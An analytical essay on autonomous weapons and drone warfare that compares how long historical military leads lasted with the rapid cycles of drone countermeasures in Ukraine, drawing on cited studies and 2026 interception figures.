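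Even determined governments struggle to avoid Chinese parts. Ukraine has tried for years and still depends on some of them. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. American manufacturers also compete with other domestic industries for parts. Blue Water Autonomy, which makes uncrewed ships, needs engines from the same production lines that supply generators to AI data centres.

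China could gain a large advantage in a long war by keeping its drone parts for itself. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* warns that an arms race in autonomous weapons could ultimately favour Beijing because of its factories, commercial drone makers and low costs. But China's share of the drone market reflects peacetime sales, mostly to civilians. A camera drone needs a warhead, protection against jamming and a trained unit before it is of much use in a war.

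### What went wrong with Replicator

The United States tried to build such a force quickly with its Replicator programme. By late 2024 the programme had approached over 500 companies and given contracts to more than 30, and the Belfer Center thought Replicator had made significant progress. But by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of the several thousand systems promised.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The programme had no budget of its own, so it used money from the army, navy and air force, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of the services chose the weapons. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, loitering munitions that had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead.

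Even complete success would have produced a small force by Ukrainian standards, since Ukraine would use up 3,000 drones in eight hours. At about $100,000 each, 3,000 Switchblades cost $300 million, which would buy at least 300,000 of the drones Ukraine gets for under $1,000 each, or about a month's supply. A Switchblade is more elaborate than these drones, but it is hardly a hundred times as useful.

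### Eight barriers, and what a total war would remove

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including Replicator's problems. He also considers what would happen to each barrier in a total war against an equally strong opponent.

| Barrier | American example | Would total war remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The US Navy keeps only a tiny share of the data its warships produce, so it has little to train software on | Partly; money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
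| Cultural inertia | The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone that some units left at home | Mostly, once the old methods had failed in battle |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Mostly |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the US Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Mostly, and sooner than the others |
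| Industrial challenges | American factories lack alternatives to many Chinese parts | Partly; output would rise, but missing parts and high wages would remain |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Partly; commanders would still want some proof of reliability |
| Integration into units | In 2024 a captain fighting the Houthis delayed an AI update to the ship because of doubts about using it in combat | Only slightly; training and reorganisation take months or years |
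| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Partly; approval would be faster, but commanders would keep control |

In Ukraine, testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years before 2022. The war has cut that to as little as two weeks. Soldiers accept the risk of faster approval because the drones are cheap and they can stop using a bad one. An army would be less willing to take that risk with an expensive autonomous aircraft.

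Other delays continue even in wartime. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently. During the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. Steckler concludes that what an army has built and practised with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during one.

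This is the best argument for a lasting lead, because an opponent who starts late cannot make up the lost years during a war. But Steckler studied only the United States. Its military is old and successful and hasn't faced an existential threat for decades, so its barriers may be unusually high, though his evidence doesn't show that China's are lower. The barriers also slow whichever state is ahead. A country could invent the best autonomous weapon but take so long to absorb it that its rivals catch up.

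### American and Chinese programmes in late 2026

The Pentagon has replaced Replicator's approach with several larger programmes. Drone Dominance offers over $1 billion in contracts to companies that compete in practical trials. Through SkyFoundry, the US Army aims to obtain millions of drones within two to three years. The Pentagon has also put each family of weapons under a single official, which should prevent the kind of split responsibility that hampered the Switchblade. In 2025, however, it ordered its testing office's staff cut by nearly 74 percent. Steckler fears that such cuts will leave soldiers with equipment they cannot trust.

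Deliveries have increased since Replicator. In November 2026 Seapower Magazine reported that a Pentagon office had supplied over 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East, but only a small share were one-way attack drones. Steckler expects many cheap drones with human pilots in the near future, and far fewer large autonomous aircraft. One of these aircraft is Anduril's YFQ-44A, which will accompany crewed fighters and has room for better sensors and computers. In a report whose chronology ends in December 2024, the Belfer Center thought that the fully autonomous weapons the United States would need to defend Taiwan were at least five years away. Russia's attack on Zaporizhzhia came less than five years later, but used a far simpler weapon than a war across the Pacific would require.

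China's programmes are harder to judge because China reveals less about them. Steckler mentions reports that Chinese soldiers are training for "counter-AI warfare", in which they corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its software and attack its data centres. Ding and Dafoe note that Chinese planners tend to favour "trump card" weapons against particular American strengths, which is almost the opposite of spreading a technology throughout the armed forces. China's soldiers also have no experience of a drone war like Ukraine's. It is therefore much easier for outsiders to estimate how many drones China could build than how well it would use them.

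### A lead in output and skill

A state that got ahead in this way would have more drones than its rivals and people better at using them, though the weapons themselves might be nearly the same. How long the lead lasted would depend on how quickly a rival could expand production and how quickly drones went out of date.

Suppose the leader makes 300,000 drones a month and its rival makes 30,000, but the rival doubles its output every six months. After about 20 months the rival matches the leader's monthly output, but by then the leader has built 6 million drones and the rival about 2.3 million. If all of them are still useful, the leader has 2.6 times as many, and under Lanchester's square law the rival's drones would have to be about 6.5 times as effective to offset that. But if drones become obsolete within a few months, the leader's older stock is of little use and its advantage is almost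 gone. The leader could also expand, and a rival without motors or batteries could not keep doubling.

Skill also takes time to acquire. Ukrainian soldiers say a drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, and Ukraine trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025. This skill is tacit knowledge of the kind Gilli and Gilli describe, which a rival cannot steal from a server. Autonomy may make it less valuable, though, because software would do more of the pilot's job and is easier to copy than experience. Planning, maintenance and the habit of adapting every few weeks would still be hard to learn.

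Rivals would usually see such a lead coming, because factories and schools for tens of thousands of operators are hard to hide. They might have years of warning, though Replicator shows that a state can see the danger clearly and still respond slowly.

A rival can also get what it lacks from its allies. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, working with the British-based firm Skycutter, won the first phase of Drone Dominance with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The Pentagon asked Ukraine for help against Iranian drones, after turning down an earlier offer. Russia also relied on Iran for the Shahed. Allies can supply designs, components and instructors within months, much faster than a country could develop them alone.

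China's lead in production would therefore be most dangerous to an opponent that China could cut off from outside supplies. Taiwan is the clearest case, since a Chinese blockade could stop both parts and finished drones from reaching the island. Taiwan would have to fight with what it had stockpiled or could make from local materials, and China's lead could last as long as the blockade.

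## How long earlier military leads lasted

The four arguments so far imply different things about past military leads. If massed weapons can overwhelm any opponent, the first state to field a new weapon in large numbers should usually have won before its rivals could respond. If rivals copy quickly, leads should have been short wherever the weapon was cheap or already on sale. If tactics and countermeasures are the main way to offset a new weapon, leads should have faded before rivals had the same weapon. If industry and organisation make a lead last, rivals should have kept losing even after they bought the same equipment.

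Six well-known leads, from Prussia's in 1866 to the American lead in armed drones after 2001, give some support to each prediction. They differ in what the first user gained, how long a rival took to match or counter the lead, and why it took that long.

### Prussian rifles and railways

In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks. Its infantry carried the needle gun, a rifle that loaded at the rear of the barrel, so soldiers could reload it while lying down. Austrian soldiers usually stood to ram each bullet down the muzzle, and they fired far more slowly. At the battle of Königgrätz, Austria lost more than 40,000 men killed, wounded, missing or captured, and Prussia lost about 9,000.

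Prussia's lead in rifles ended almost at once. In 1866 France adopted the Chassepot, a breech-loader with about twice the needle gun's range. But France still lost the war of 1870 against Prussia and its German allies. The Germans had better artillery, and their railways brought more than 400,000 soldiers to the border in about three weeks, while many French reservists were still looking for their regiments.

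Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together. No country could keep a lead in railways themselves, because companies were building them everywhere to carry freight. In the four years between Prussia's wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, France had time to replace its rifle but not to rebuild its staff, reserves and timetables. Other armies reorganised only after Prussia had won both wars.

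The needle gun also shows that a cheap weapon can spread slowly if other armies do not want it. Prussia began issuing it in the 1840s. Other armies knew about it, but many officers expected soldiers to waste ammunition with such a rifle. Prussia's rivals therefore did not try to catch up for some 20 years, then caught up very quickly after its victory at Königgrätz changed their minds.

### The machine gun

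At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed about 10,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state in a few hours and lost fewer than 50. The army had Maxim machine guns, which could fire up to 600 rounds a minute, but it also had modern rifles, artillery and gunboats on the Nile, so the Maxims were only part of the reason it won. The Mahdist state never matched any of these weapons, and it ceased to exist within 15 months.

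Britain's lead in machine guns was small against opponents who could afford to buy them. Thirteen months after Omdurman, Britain went to war with the Boers of South Africa, who had bought automatic guns from Maxim's company. By 1914 every major European army had machine guns. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, the British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties, including over 19,000 dead, in an attack on German trenches. Artillery killed more soldiers than machine guns did over the whole war, but machine guns made crossing open ground extremely dangerous.

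In the First World War, it took about three years to find a good answer to trench defences. *Cavalry to Computer*, by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich in The National Interest, describes how nearly 500 British tanks broke the German lines along a 12-kilometre front within hours at Cambrai in November 1917. The tanks often broke down, and British commanders had not expected such success and had no plan for exploiting it.

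The same gun gave Britain a permanent advantage over one opponent but none over another, because the two opponents could not buy the same weapons.

### Aircraft carriers

Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and Japan and the United States had carriers by 1922. The British navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw carriers mainly as a source of aircraft to spot targets for the battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and came to use the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack by itself. By the late 1930s both had overtaken Britain. Krepinevich adds that planning was easier for them because each was preparing for a war against the other, while Britain had to prepare for a European war, colonial wars and a war with Japan.

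Japan was the first to use aircraft carriers in a mass attack, at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Six months later, at Midway, it lost four carriers and the United States lost one. Sources disagree about which navy deserves credit for the innovation. In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, the historian Richard Overy (2024) describes American carrier warfare as an imitation of Japan's. An analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the US Navy with a distinctive way of operating that gave it a decisive advantage over Japan. Production mattered more than who innovated, because Japan's economy was less than a fifth the size of America's and it could not replace the ships it lost.

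No country has matched the American carrier fleet since 1945. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had been working on carrier operations for 20 years and was only beginning to be good at them. Navies learn slowly how to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with other ships. China commissioned its third carrier in November 2025 but has never used its carriers in a war.

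### German armoured warfare

In May 1940 Germany attacked France with concentrated tank divisions and close air support, and France surrendered in six weeks. France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany. The German advantage came from grouping tanks together, separately from foot soldiers, and directing them by radio.

France had seen Germany use the same methods in Poland eight months earlier, but the French army remained, in Krepinevich's words, "remarkably, indeed fatally, resistant to innovation". Britain had led in armoured warfare after the First World War but failed to keep its lead.

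Germany's other enemies had more time, and its lead over them lasted three to four years. In *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, the defence analyst and former US Air Force officer Barry Watts (2013) dates its end to 1943, when Soviet armoured forces fought the German army to a standstill, most famously at Kursk. By 1944 the US Army had more motor vehicles for its size than the German army and worked just as closely with aircraft.

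That was long enough to conquer Poland and France but not the Soviet Union, which could retreat hundreds of kilometres, move its factories east and keep fighting. Overy notes that by the end of the war the Allies were fighting the same way as Germany, with far more tanks and aircraft. A short lead can decide a war if the opponent has nowhere to retreat, so this case is the best historical support for the argument that a first mover could win before anyone responds.

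### Precision-guided weapons

In the 1991 Gulf War, American F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 percent of the missions and hit 40 percent of the strategic targets. An American study after the war estimated that a ton of guided weapons was typically as effective as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Fewer than 8 percent of the weapons in the 1991 air campaign were guided, compared with over 60 percent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

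Watts found in 2013 that long-range precision strike was still virtually an American monopoly, although many American observers in the 1990s had expected other countries to acquire it quickly. By "long-range" he means that the attacker needs a network of sensors and communications to find a target and hit it almost at once. A missile aimed at a moving ship 1,000 kilometres away is long-range because someone has to keep updating the ship's position during the flight. Bombing a telephone exchange at a known address counts as short-range, however far the aircraft has flown.

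Watts gives two reasons for the slow spread. The first is that other countries had less need of such a system or were unwilling to pay for it. Russia had the technical ability but not the money, and Britain and France would not invest in it. The second reason is that the system was very hard to build. In 1991 American forces had almost no success destroying Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when pilots nearby had just seen one fire.

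Watts expected short-range precision weapons, by contrast, to spread widely within a decade and eventually to reach groups such as Hezbollah. The US Army, for example, was developing a guidance kit, with a target price under $3,000, that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. Half of the shells fitted with it would land within 30 metres of the target, compared with 260 metres for unguided shells at a range of 30 kilometres. Short-range precision weapons did spread as Watts expected, and War on the Rocks describes how the Houthis now attack ships in the Red Sea with Iranian one-way attack drones and with versions they build themselves.

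It is harder to say when the long-range lead ended, or whether it has. Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, thought the American edge had lasted 20 years and would erode from then on. Overy judges the edge "slender at best" by 2024 and thinks China and Russia caught up quickly. Overy and Watts disagree partly because they wrote 11 years apart, and China built many more missiles in that time. But Overy acknowledges that Russia's precision weapons did not keep its invasion of Ukraine from becoming a slow war of infantry and artillery. Twenty years is a safe estimate of how long the lead lasted, though 30 is possible if China's network would perform worse in a war than it does on paper.

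### Armed drones since 2001

The United States successfully tested an armed Predator drone in early 2001 and used it in Afghanistan later that year. Its ally Israel was using armed drones by about 2004, and Britain, another ally, bought American ones in 2007. Among America's opponents, Iran had an armed drone in service around 2014 and Russia in 2020.

These dates come from Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), which lists 54 states. MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance, the class of large reusable drones that includes the Reaper and the TB2. The list gives no date for China. Sorted by the year of first delivery or use, the other 53 show how the pace changed:

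| Period | New operators | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | 3 | 3 |
| 2011–2015 | 6 | 9 |
| 2016–2020 | 11 | 20 |
| 2021–November 2026 | 33 | 53 |

The number of countries operating armed drones has doubled about every four years since 2010. Growth sped up because new sellers entered the market. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 international agreement, discourages exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It restrained American sales but still allowed other countries to sell lighter aircraft. According to Drone Wars UK's *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018), Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt began operating Chinese models after 2013. Turkey then became the main supplier, providing 24 countries with their first armed drones after the start of 2021, nearly three-quarters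 of the new operators in that period. Morocco agreed to pay $70 million for 13 Turkish drones, or a little over $5 million each, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace*.

Political scientists have studied the spread of drones statistically. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and that democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed ones. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states would obtain the most sophisticated models. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, covered 1994 to 2019 and found that a country's type of government made no significant difference until 2011, after which non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. They attribute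 this change to China's entry into the export market. Countries that wanted status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

Both studies explain which countries acquire drones, not how many years a lead lasts. But the break in 2011 provides some evidence about how fast drones spread, because it came when a supplier became willing to sell technology that was already ten years old.

Buying an armed drone is also much easier than using one well. In 2019 a US military report suggested that only one of Iraq's Chinese drones still worked, because of crashes and maintenance problems. Jordan was unhappy with its six and put them up for sale. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige, and foreigners probably fly the ones in Libya. Counting users instead of owners avoids this problem, though these counts also include smaller drones. Lawfare cites figures showing that 16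 states used drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023, while the number of non-state groups that had launched a drone attack rose from 6 to 91.

For many years the United States used its large drones mostly against people who could not shoot them down. But by mid-August 2026, according to Small Wars Journal, Iran and the Houthis had destroyed more than 70 American Predators and Reapers, worth over $1 billion. Neither Iran nor the Houthis have strong air defences. Goxho (2026) argues that cheap drones have turned remote warfare from a Western advantage into something that states and armed groups share.

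Small drones spread even faster than large ones. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year.

### The lead times compared

The table adds three leads that other parts of the argument rely on: the Dreadnought battleship, the stealth fighter and the atomic bomb.

| Innovation | First user | Who matched it, and when | Lead |
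|---|---|---|---|
| Breech-loading rifle | Prussia, 1866 | France, 1866–70 | Under 4 years |
| Mobilisation by railway | Prussia, 1866 | Other European armies, after 1870 | More than 4 years |
| Machine gun | Britain, 1898 | The Boers, 1899; all major European armies by 1914 | About 1 year |
| Dreadnought | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909–11 | 3–5 years |
| Aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 | Japan and the United States, 1922 | 4 years |
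| Armoured warfare | Germany, 1939–40 | Soviet Union, 1943 | 3–4 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Large carrier fleet | United States, 1945 | Nobody | 81 years so far |
| Long-range precision strike | United States, 1991 | China, at least partly, by the early 2020s | 20–30 years |
| Large armed drone | United States, 2001 | Iran, about 2014; Russia, 2020 | 13–19 years |
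| Stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017, with an inferior aircraft | 12 years |

In the older cases, a lead in a single weapon lasted at most about five years once another great power was trying to match it. The American leads that began in 1991 or later all lasted more than ten years. One explanation, offered by Gilli and Gilli, is that weapons have become too complex to copy easily. Another is that nobody was trying very hard for much of this period, because the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was poor, and most other rich countries were American allies.

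Earlier military leads lasted partly because the technology was hard to match and partly because rivals didn't try hard to match it. The Soviet navy tried hard to build a carrier force and failed, and China put great effort into its stealth fighter, so the American leads in those areas survived serious competition. Large armed drones are much simpler. Turkey developed its own by 2016, yet Russia, with a far bigger arms industry, took until 2020. Lack of money and interest explains that delay better than technical difficulty does. Rivals therefore made no serious effort to end much of the American lead in drones and precision strike.

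The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. The bomb was among the most expensive and difficult projects of its time, but the Soviet Union built its own through a serious effort, helped by spies, even though its economy was much smaller than that of the United States and much of its territory was in ruins.

Most of the table fits Horowitz's theory that military innovations spread more slowly when they require more money and organisational change. Carrier fleets and long-range precision strike required a great deal of both and have spread most slowly, while rifles and machine guns required little of either. The Dreadnought was expensive but required little organisational change, and a rich rival matched it quickly. A review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* adds that the ship helped Germany reduce Britain's lead, because Germany had no large old fleet to replace.

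A cheap weapon can spread very slowly if it depends on a rare skill, as the longbow did. In the fourteenth century English archers cost much less to equip and train than the armoured horsemen they defeated, but England had built up its supply of archers over decades of fighting the Scots and the Welsh. The archers won at Crécy in 1346, yet according to Krepinevich the French army did not take full advantage of the new infantry methods until late in the fifteenth century.

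Stalemate also does not always follow when both sides have the same weapon. When both sides had machine guns, neither could advance. But on the Eastern Front after 1943, where both sides had tank armies, the fighting moved hundreds of kilometres and the side with more tanks won. Both sides had carriers at Midway, where a single day changed the course of the war. A weapon that both sides have seems to produce stalemate when it is easier to use from a prepared position than on the attack. Whether cheap drones fit this description is still uncertain, since they can defend a trench or fly far behind the front.

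### Why the record is a weak guide

People remember these cases because the innovations mattered. The sample therefore leaves out new weapons that gave their owners no advantage, which makes new weapons look more decisive than they are. Germany, for example, led the world in guided bombs, rockets and cruise missiles during the Second World War, but Overy observes that these weapons did it no good. Leads that a rival ended in peacetime are also easy to overlook, because no battle showed that they existed. Leaving them out probably makes leads look longer than they were.

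The sample is also small, since Krepinevich counts at most ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. If each had a one in four chance of producing a lead of more than 20 years, the chance that none of the ten would do so is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. So even if every past lead had been short, a long one in future could still be fairly likely.

The length of a lead also depends on the dates chosen. The American lead in stealth fighters lasted 12 years if we count from the F-22, but 34 if we count from 1983, when the F-117 entered service. The United States used about 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia in the year from February 1972, slightly more than it used in the Gulf War, so its lead in precision weapons could begin two decades earlier than the table suggests. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but did not equal it in intercontinental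 nuclear weapons until the early 1970s. Counting to a rival's first working copy gives a shorter lead than counting to an equal force, so people can choose the end date that suits their argument.

The cases also differ in wealth and politics. Germany, which led in armoured warfare, and Japan, which led in carriers, were each poorer than their combined enemies. They lost their leads partly because those enemies could build so much more. If the richest state had pioneered armoured warfare, its lead might have lasted longer, so the German case is a poor guide to what China or the United States could do with a similar head start.

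### Where cheap autonomous weapons fit

A cheap drone that picks its own target is more like the machine gun and the breech-loading rifle than the aircraft carrier, because it costs little, its parts are on sale, and launching it takes no rare skill. It also lacks both conditions that prolonged recent American leads: it isn't complex by the standards of modern weapons, and several powerful states are trying hard to build it. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes rapid spread in 2025 and an arms race in countermeasures. The historical pattern suggests a lead of one to four years over a capable rival. Russia's lag of about a year behind Ukraine's first test is consistent with this.

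The first state to build a working network that coordinates thousands of autonomous weapons might keep its lead for ten years or more. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia flew to a place that people had chosen in advance, which makes them short-range weapons in Watts's sense. To hunt mobile launchers or a moving army across a whole country, a state would need the kind of network that took the United States decades to build and that failed against the Scuds in 1991. Other states copied the guided shell quickly, as forecasters in the 1990s expected, but they did not copy the network as quickly.

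Even the network might spread faster this time if software took over much of the coordination that carrier crews learn by practice, because a rival could copy the software. The rival would still need satellites, radios and commanders who trusted the system.

Either of two outcomes would show that cheap autonomous weapons break the pattern. The first is that a rival with money, parts, captured examples and an urgent need still has nothing comparable after five years. No cheap weapon has given a lead that long over a great power that was seriously trying to match it. The second is that a state uses a large coordinated force of these weapons successfully in war and a rival has its own within a year or two. Organisation would then no longer slow copying the way it did for carriers and precision strike. Neither has happened, since no state has yet used such a force.

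## Whether countermeasures have kept up with drones in Ukraine

Jamming is one of the cheapest ways to stop a drone, but a drone that chooses its own target has no radio link to jam. If neither army in Ukraine could find another defence, the war would support the argument that massed autonomous weapons can overwhelm any opponent, but if each improvement in drones were countered within months, it would support the sceptics, who expect countermeasures to make such weapons less effective. Russia and Ukraine have been through at least six rounds of improvement and countermeasure since February 2022, enough to show roughly how long a countermeasure takes to appear.

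### From Turkish drones to jets

In the first weeks of the invasion, Ukraine's Turkish TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles and missile launchers in columns that had advanced beyond their own air defences. This advantage lasted about four months. By the summer, Russia had set up radars, missiles and jammers behind a more stable front. Ukraine kept most of its TB2s away from the front because each one cost millions of dollars and it could not afford to keep losing them.

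Both armies turned to small drones instead. Ukrainian volunteers began fixing explosives to racing drones in 2022, Ukraine was using these FPV drones in large numbers by 2023, and Russia caught up within about a year. No later step changed the front as much. Erik Davis calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, which would score 13 hits even if only one in ten reached its target. An operator can also attack a tank six times before the tank comes close enough to fire back. The cost comparison assumes that a drone hit does as much damage as a missile hit, which favors the drone, because crews often need several to destroy a tank.

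An FPV drone depends on one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for video, and both armies learned to jam them. Pilots moved to new frequencies, and jammer makers adapted their jammers to cover those too. Steckler reports that some units lowered their video quality to make their drones harder to detect.

Engineers found two ways around jamming. One was terminal guidance, which Russia had first. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia's Lancet-3 drones had machine vision by mid to late 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated drones with the same ability in March 2024, three to nine months later. Moving from demonstration to mass production took longer. Russian developers first showed the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025.

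The other was the fibre-optic cable. Russia was also the first to use it widely, during the fighting in its Kursk region in the second half of 2024. Ukrainian units had their own cable-guided drones by the following winter.

Ukraine led in interceptor drones. In 2024 its pilots began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with FPV drones, and Russia started looking for ways to protect its drones the same year. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* describes detectors that picked up an interceptor's video signal and switched on a jammer, and software that made a reconnaissance drone change course and height when something approached. Ukrainian troops began finding rear-facing cameras on wrecked Shaheds in 2025. By September 2026 some Russian reconnaissance drones were firing nets at interceptors.

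In 2026 Ukraine also began using interceptors on a large scale against Shaheds. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types by May. Russia then introduced jet-powered Shaheds, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. They fly higher and much faster than the propeller models, which leaves air-defence crews less time to react.

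| Step | First side to use it | What the other side did | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish TB2 drones | Ukraine, February 2022 | Russian air defences drove them from the front by summer 2022 | About 4 months |
| FPV attack drones | Ukraine, 2022–23 | Russia copied them | About a year |
| Terminal guidance | Russia, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine demonstrated its own in March 2024 | 3–9 months |
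| Fibre-optic control | Russia, 2024 | Ukraine copied it by winter 2024–25 | Under a year |
| Interceptors against Shaheds, on a large scale | Ukraine, spring 2026 | Russia launched jets in large numbers from June 2026 | About 3 months |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | Russia, June 2026 | Ukraine stopped about three-quarters of them by late November | About 5 months |

These leads are shorter than almost all the historical ones, which lasted one to four years even when the weapon was cheap. Both armies are at war and can examine each other's wrecks, and most of the technical advances are small. Adding a guidance module to an existing drone is a much smaller change than introducing an aircraft carrier. The dates are also approximate, because a new drone usually appears at the front months before anyone reports it.

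The three months before Russia's jets appeared understate how long Russia took to develop them. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jets to producing 3,000 a month, so it must have started well before Ukraine's interceptors became a serious problem. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, former Ukrainian defence minister Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes that innovation cycles in this war often take months or weeks and sometimes days, but he is describing changes that a unit's workshop can make. A new engine and a factory to build it take years, which gives a rival time to notice. Ukraine did not use that time well, and Harasym and colleagues blame its political and military leaders for failing to foresee the jets.

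### How much terminal guidance helps

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) estimates that AI-assisted navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It says a unit can now often succeed with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

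The two claims are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones for each arrival if 12 percent arrive, and about 1.3 if 75 percent do. But the figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, and some of those companies sell the guidance. Nobody seems to have flown guided and unguided drones against the same targets in the same conditions. Ukrainian forces also expect a guided drone to strike only within a "reasonable radius" of its target, and one that lands three metres from a tank may not damage it.

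Even a much smaller improvement would justify the expense. Suppose a drone costs $500, a guidance module adds $300, and 15 percent of drones arrive without guidance:

cost per arrival without guidance = $500 / 0.15 = about $3,300

cost per arrival with guidance = $800 / 0.75 = about $1,070

The module raises the drone's price by 60 percent, so it pays for itself if the arrival rate also rises by more than 60 percent, from 15 percent to above 24 percent. Even if the CSIS figure is badly exaggerated, both armies would still have good reason to buy the modules.

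Autonomous guidance also makes pilots easier to replace. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while an ordinary FPV pilot needs months of training. But in 2024 Ukraine began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Guidance was therefore too rare to have changed the front much by the time of the study.

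### Drones on a cable

Many Ukrainian units came to counter jamming mainly by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 percent. The National Guard is only part of Ukraine's forces and may not be typical. The figure also does not directly measure how many drones hit their targets.

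A cable gives the pilot a clear picture all the way to the target, even behind a hill where a radio signal would fade. But the drone has to carry a heavy spool, it can fly only as far as the cable reaches, and the cable can snag or break. Each drone also needs its own pilot. Soldiers defend themselves with methods that do not depend on radio, such as shotguns, nets hung over supply roads, and attacks on the pilots.

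The National Guard's shift towards cable-controlled drones suggests that its soldiers trusted a human pilot more than the terminal guidance software available in 2026. If that software worked as well as its makers hope, units would have little reason to put up with a cable. Supply could also explain part of the shift, since a unit has to use the drones it gets.

### How many drones Ukraine stops

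Ukraine's success against long-range drones has risen and fallen several times. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that, after a decline during 2025, the overall interception rate recovered from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March 2026, which cut the share of drones getting through by about half. Russia then introduced jet-powered drones, and in September Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent of the 2,730 launched.

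Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that by 6 December his forces were stopping at least 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 percent of its propeller-driven Shaheds, depending on the weather. He called the remaining 20 percent of jet-powered drones "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

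Drapatyi's figures are slightly better than those of his own General Staff. *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026) reports that the General Staff counted 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones shot down that week, or 77 percent, and 91 percent of other drones stopped. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others got past the defences.

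These counts matter more than the percentages, because Russia kept launching more jets. The General Staff did not publish the number of jets for October, but its other figures reveal it. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives 6,473 launches and 4,859 drones destroyed, with rates of 66 percent for jets and 89 percent for conventional Shaheds. Those numbers agree only if about 61 percent of the drones, or roughly 3,900, were jets. Expressed as weekly averages, the autumn looks like this:

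| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per week | Share stopped | Jets not stopped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | About 640 | 55% | About 290 |
| October | About 890 | 66% | About 300 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

Ukraine's interception rate rose by 22 percentage points, but the number of jet-powered drones getting through fell by only about a tenth. Both sides had improved quickly, and people in the targeted areas were hardly safer. The attacks continued the following week, when jet-powered drones made up more than two-thirds of over 1,750 launches, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»*.

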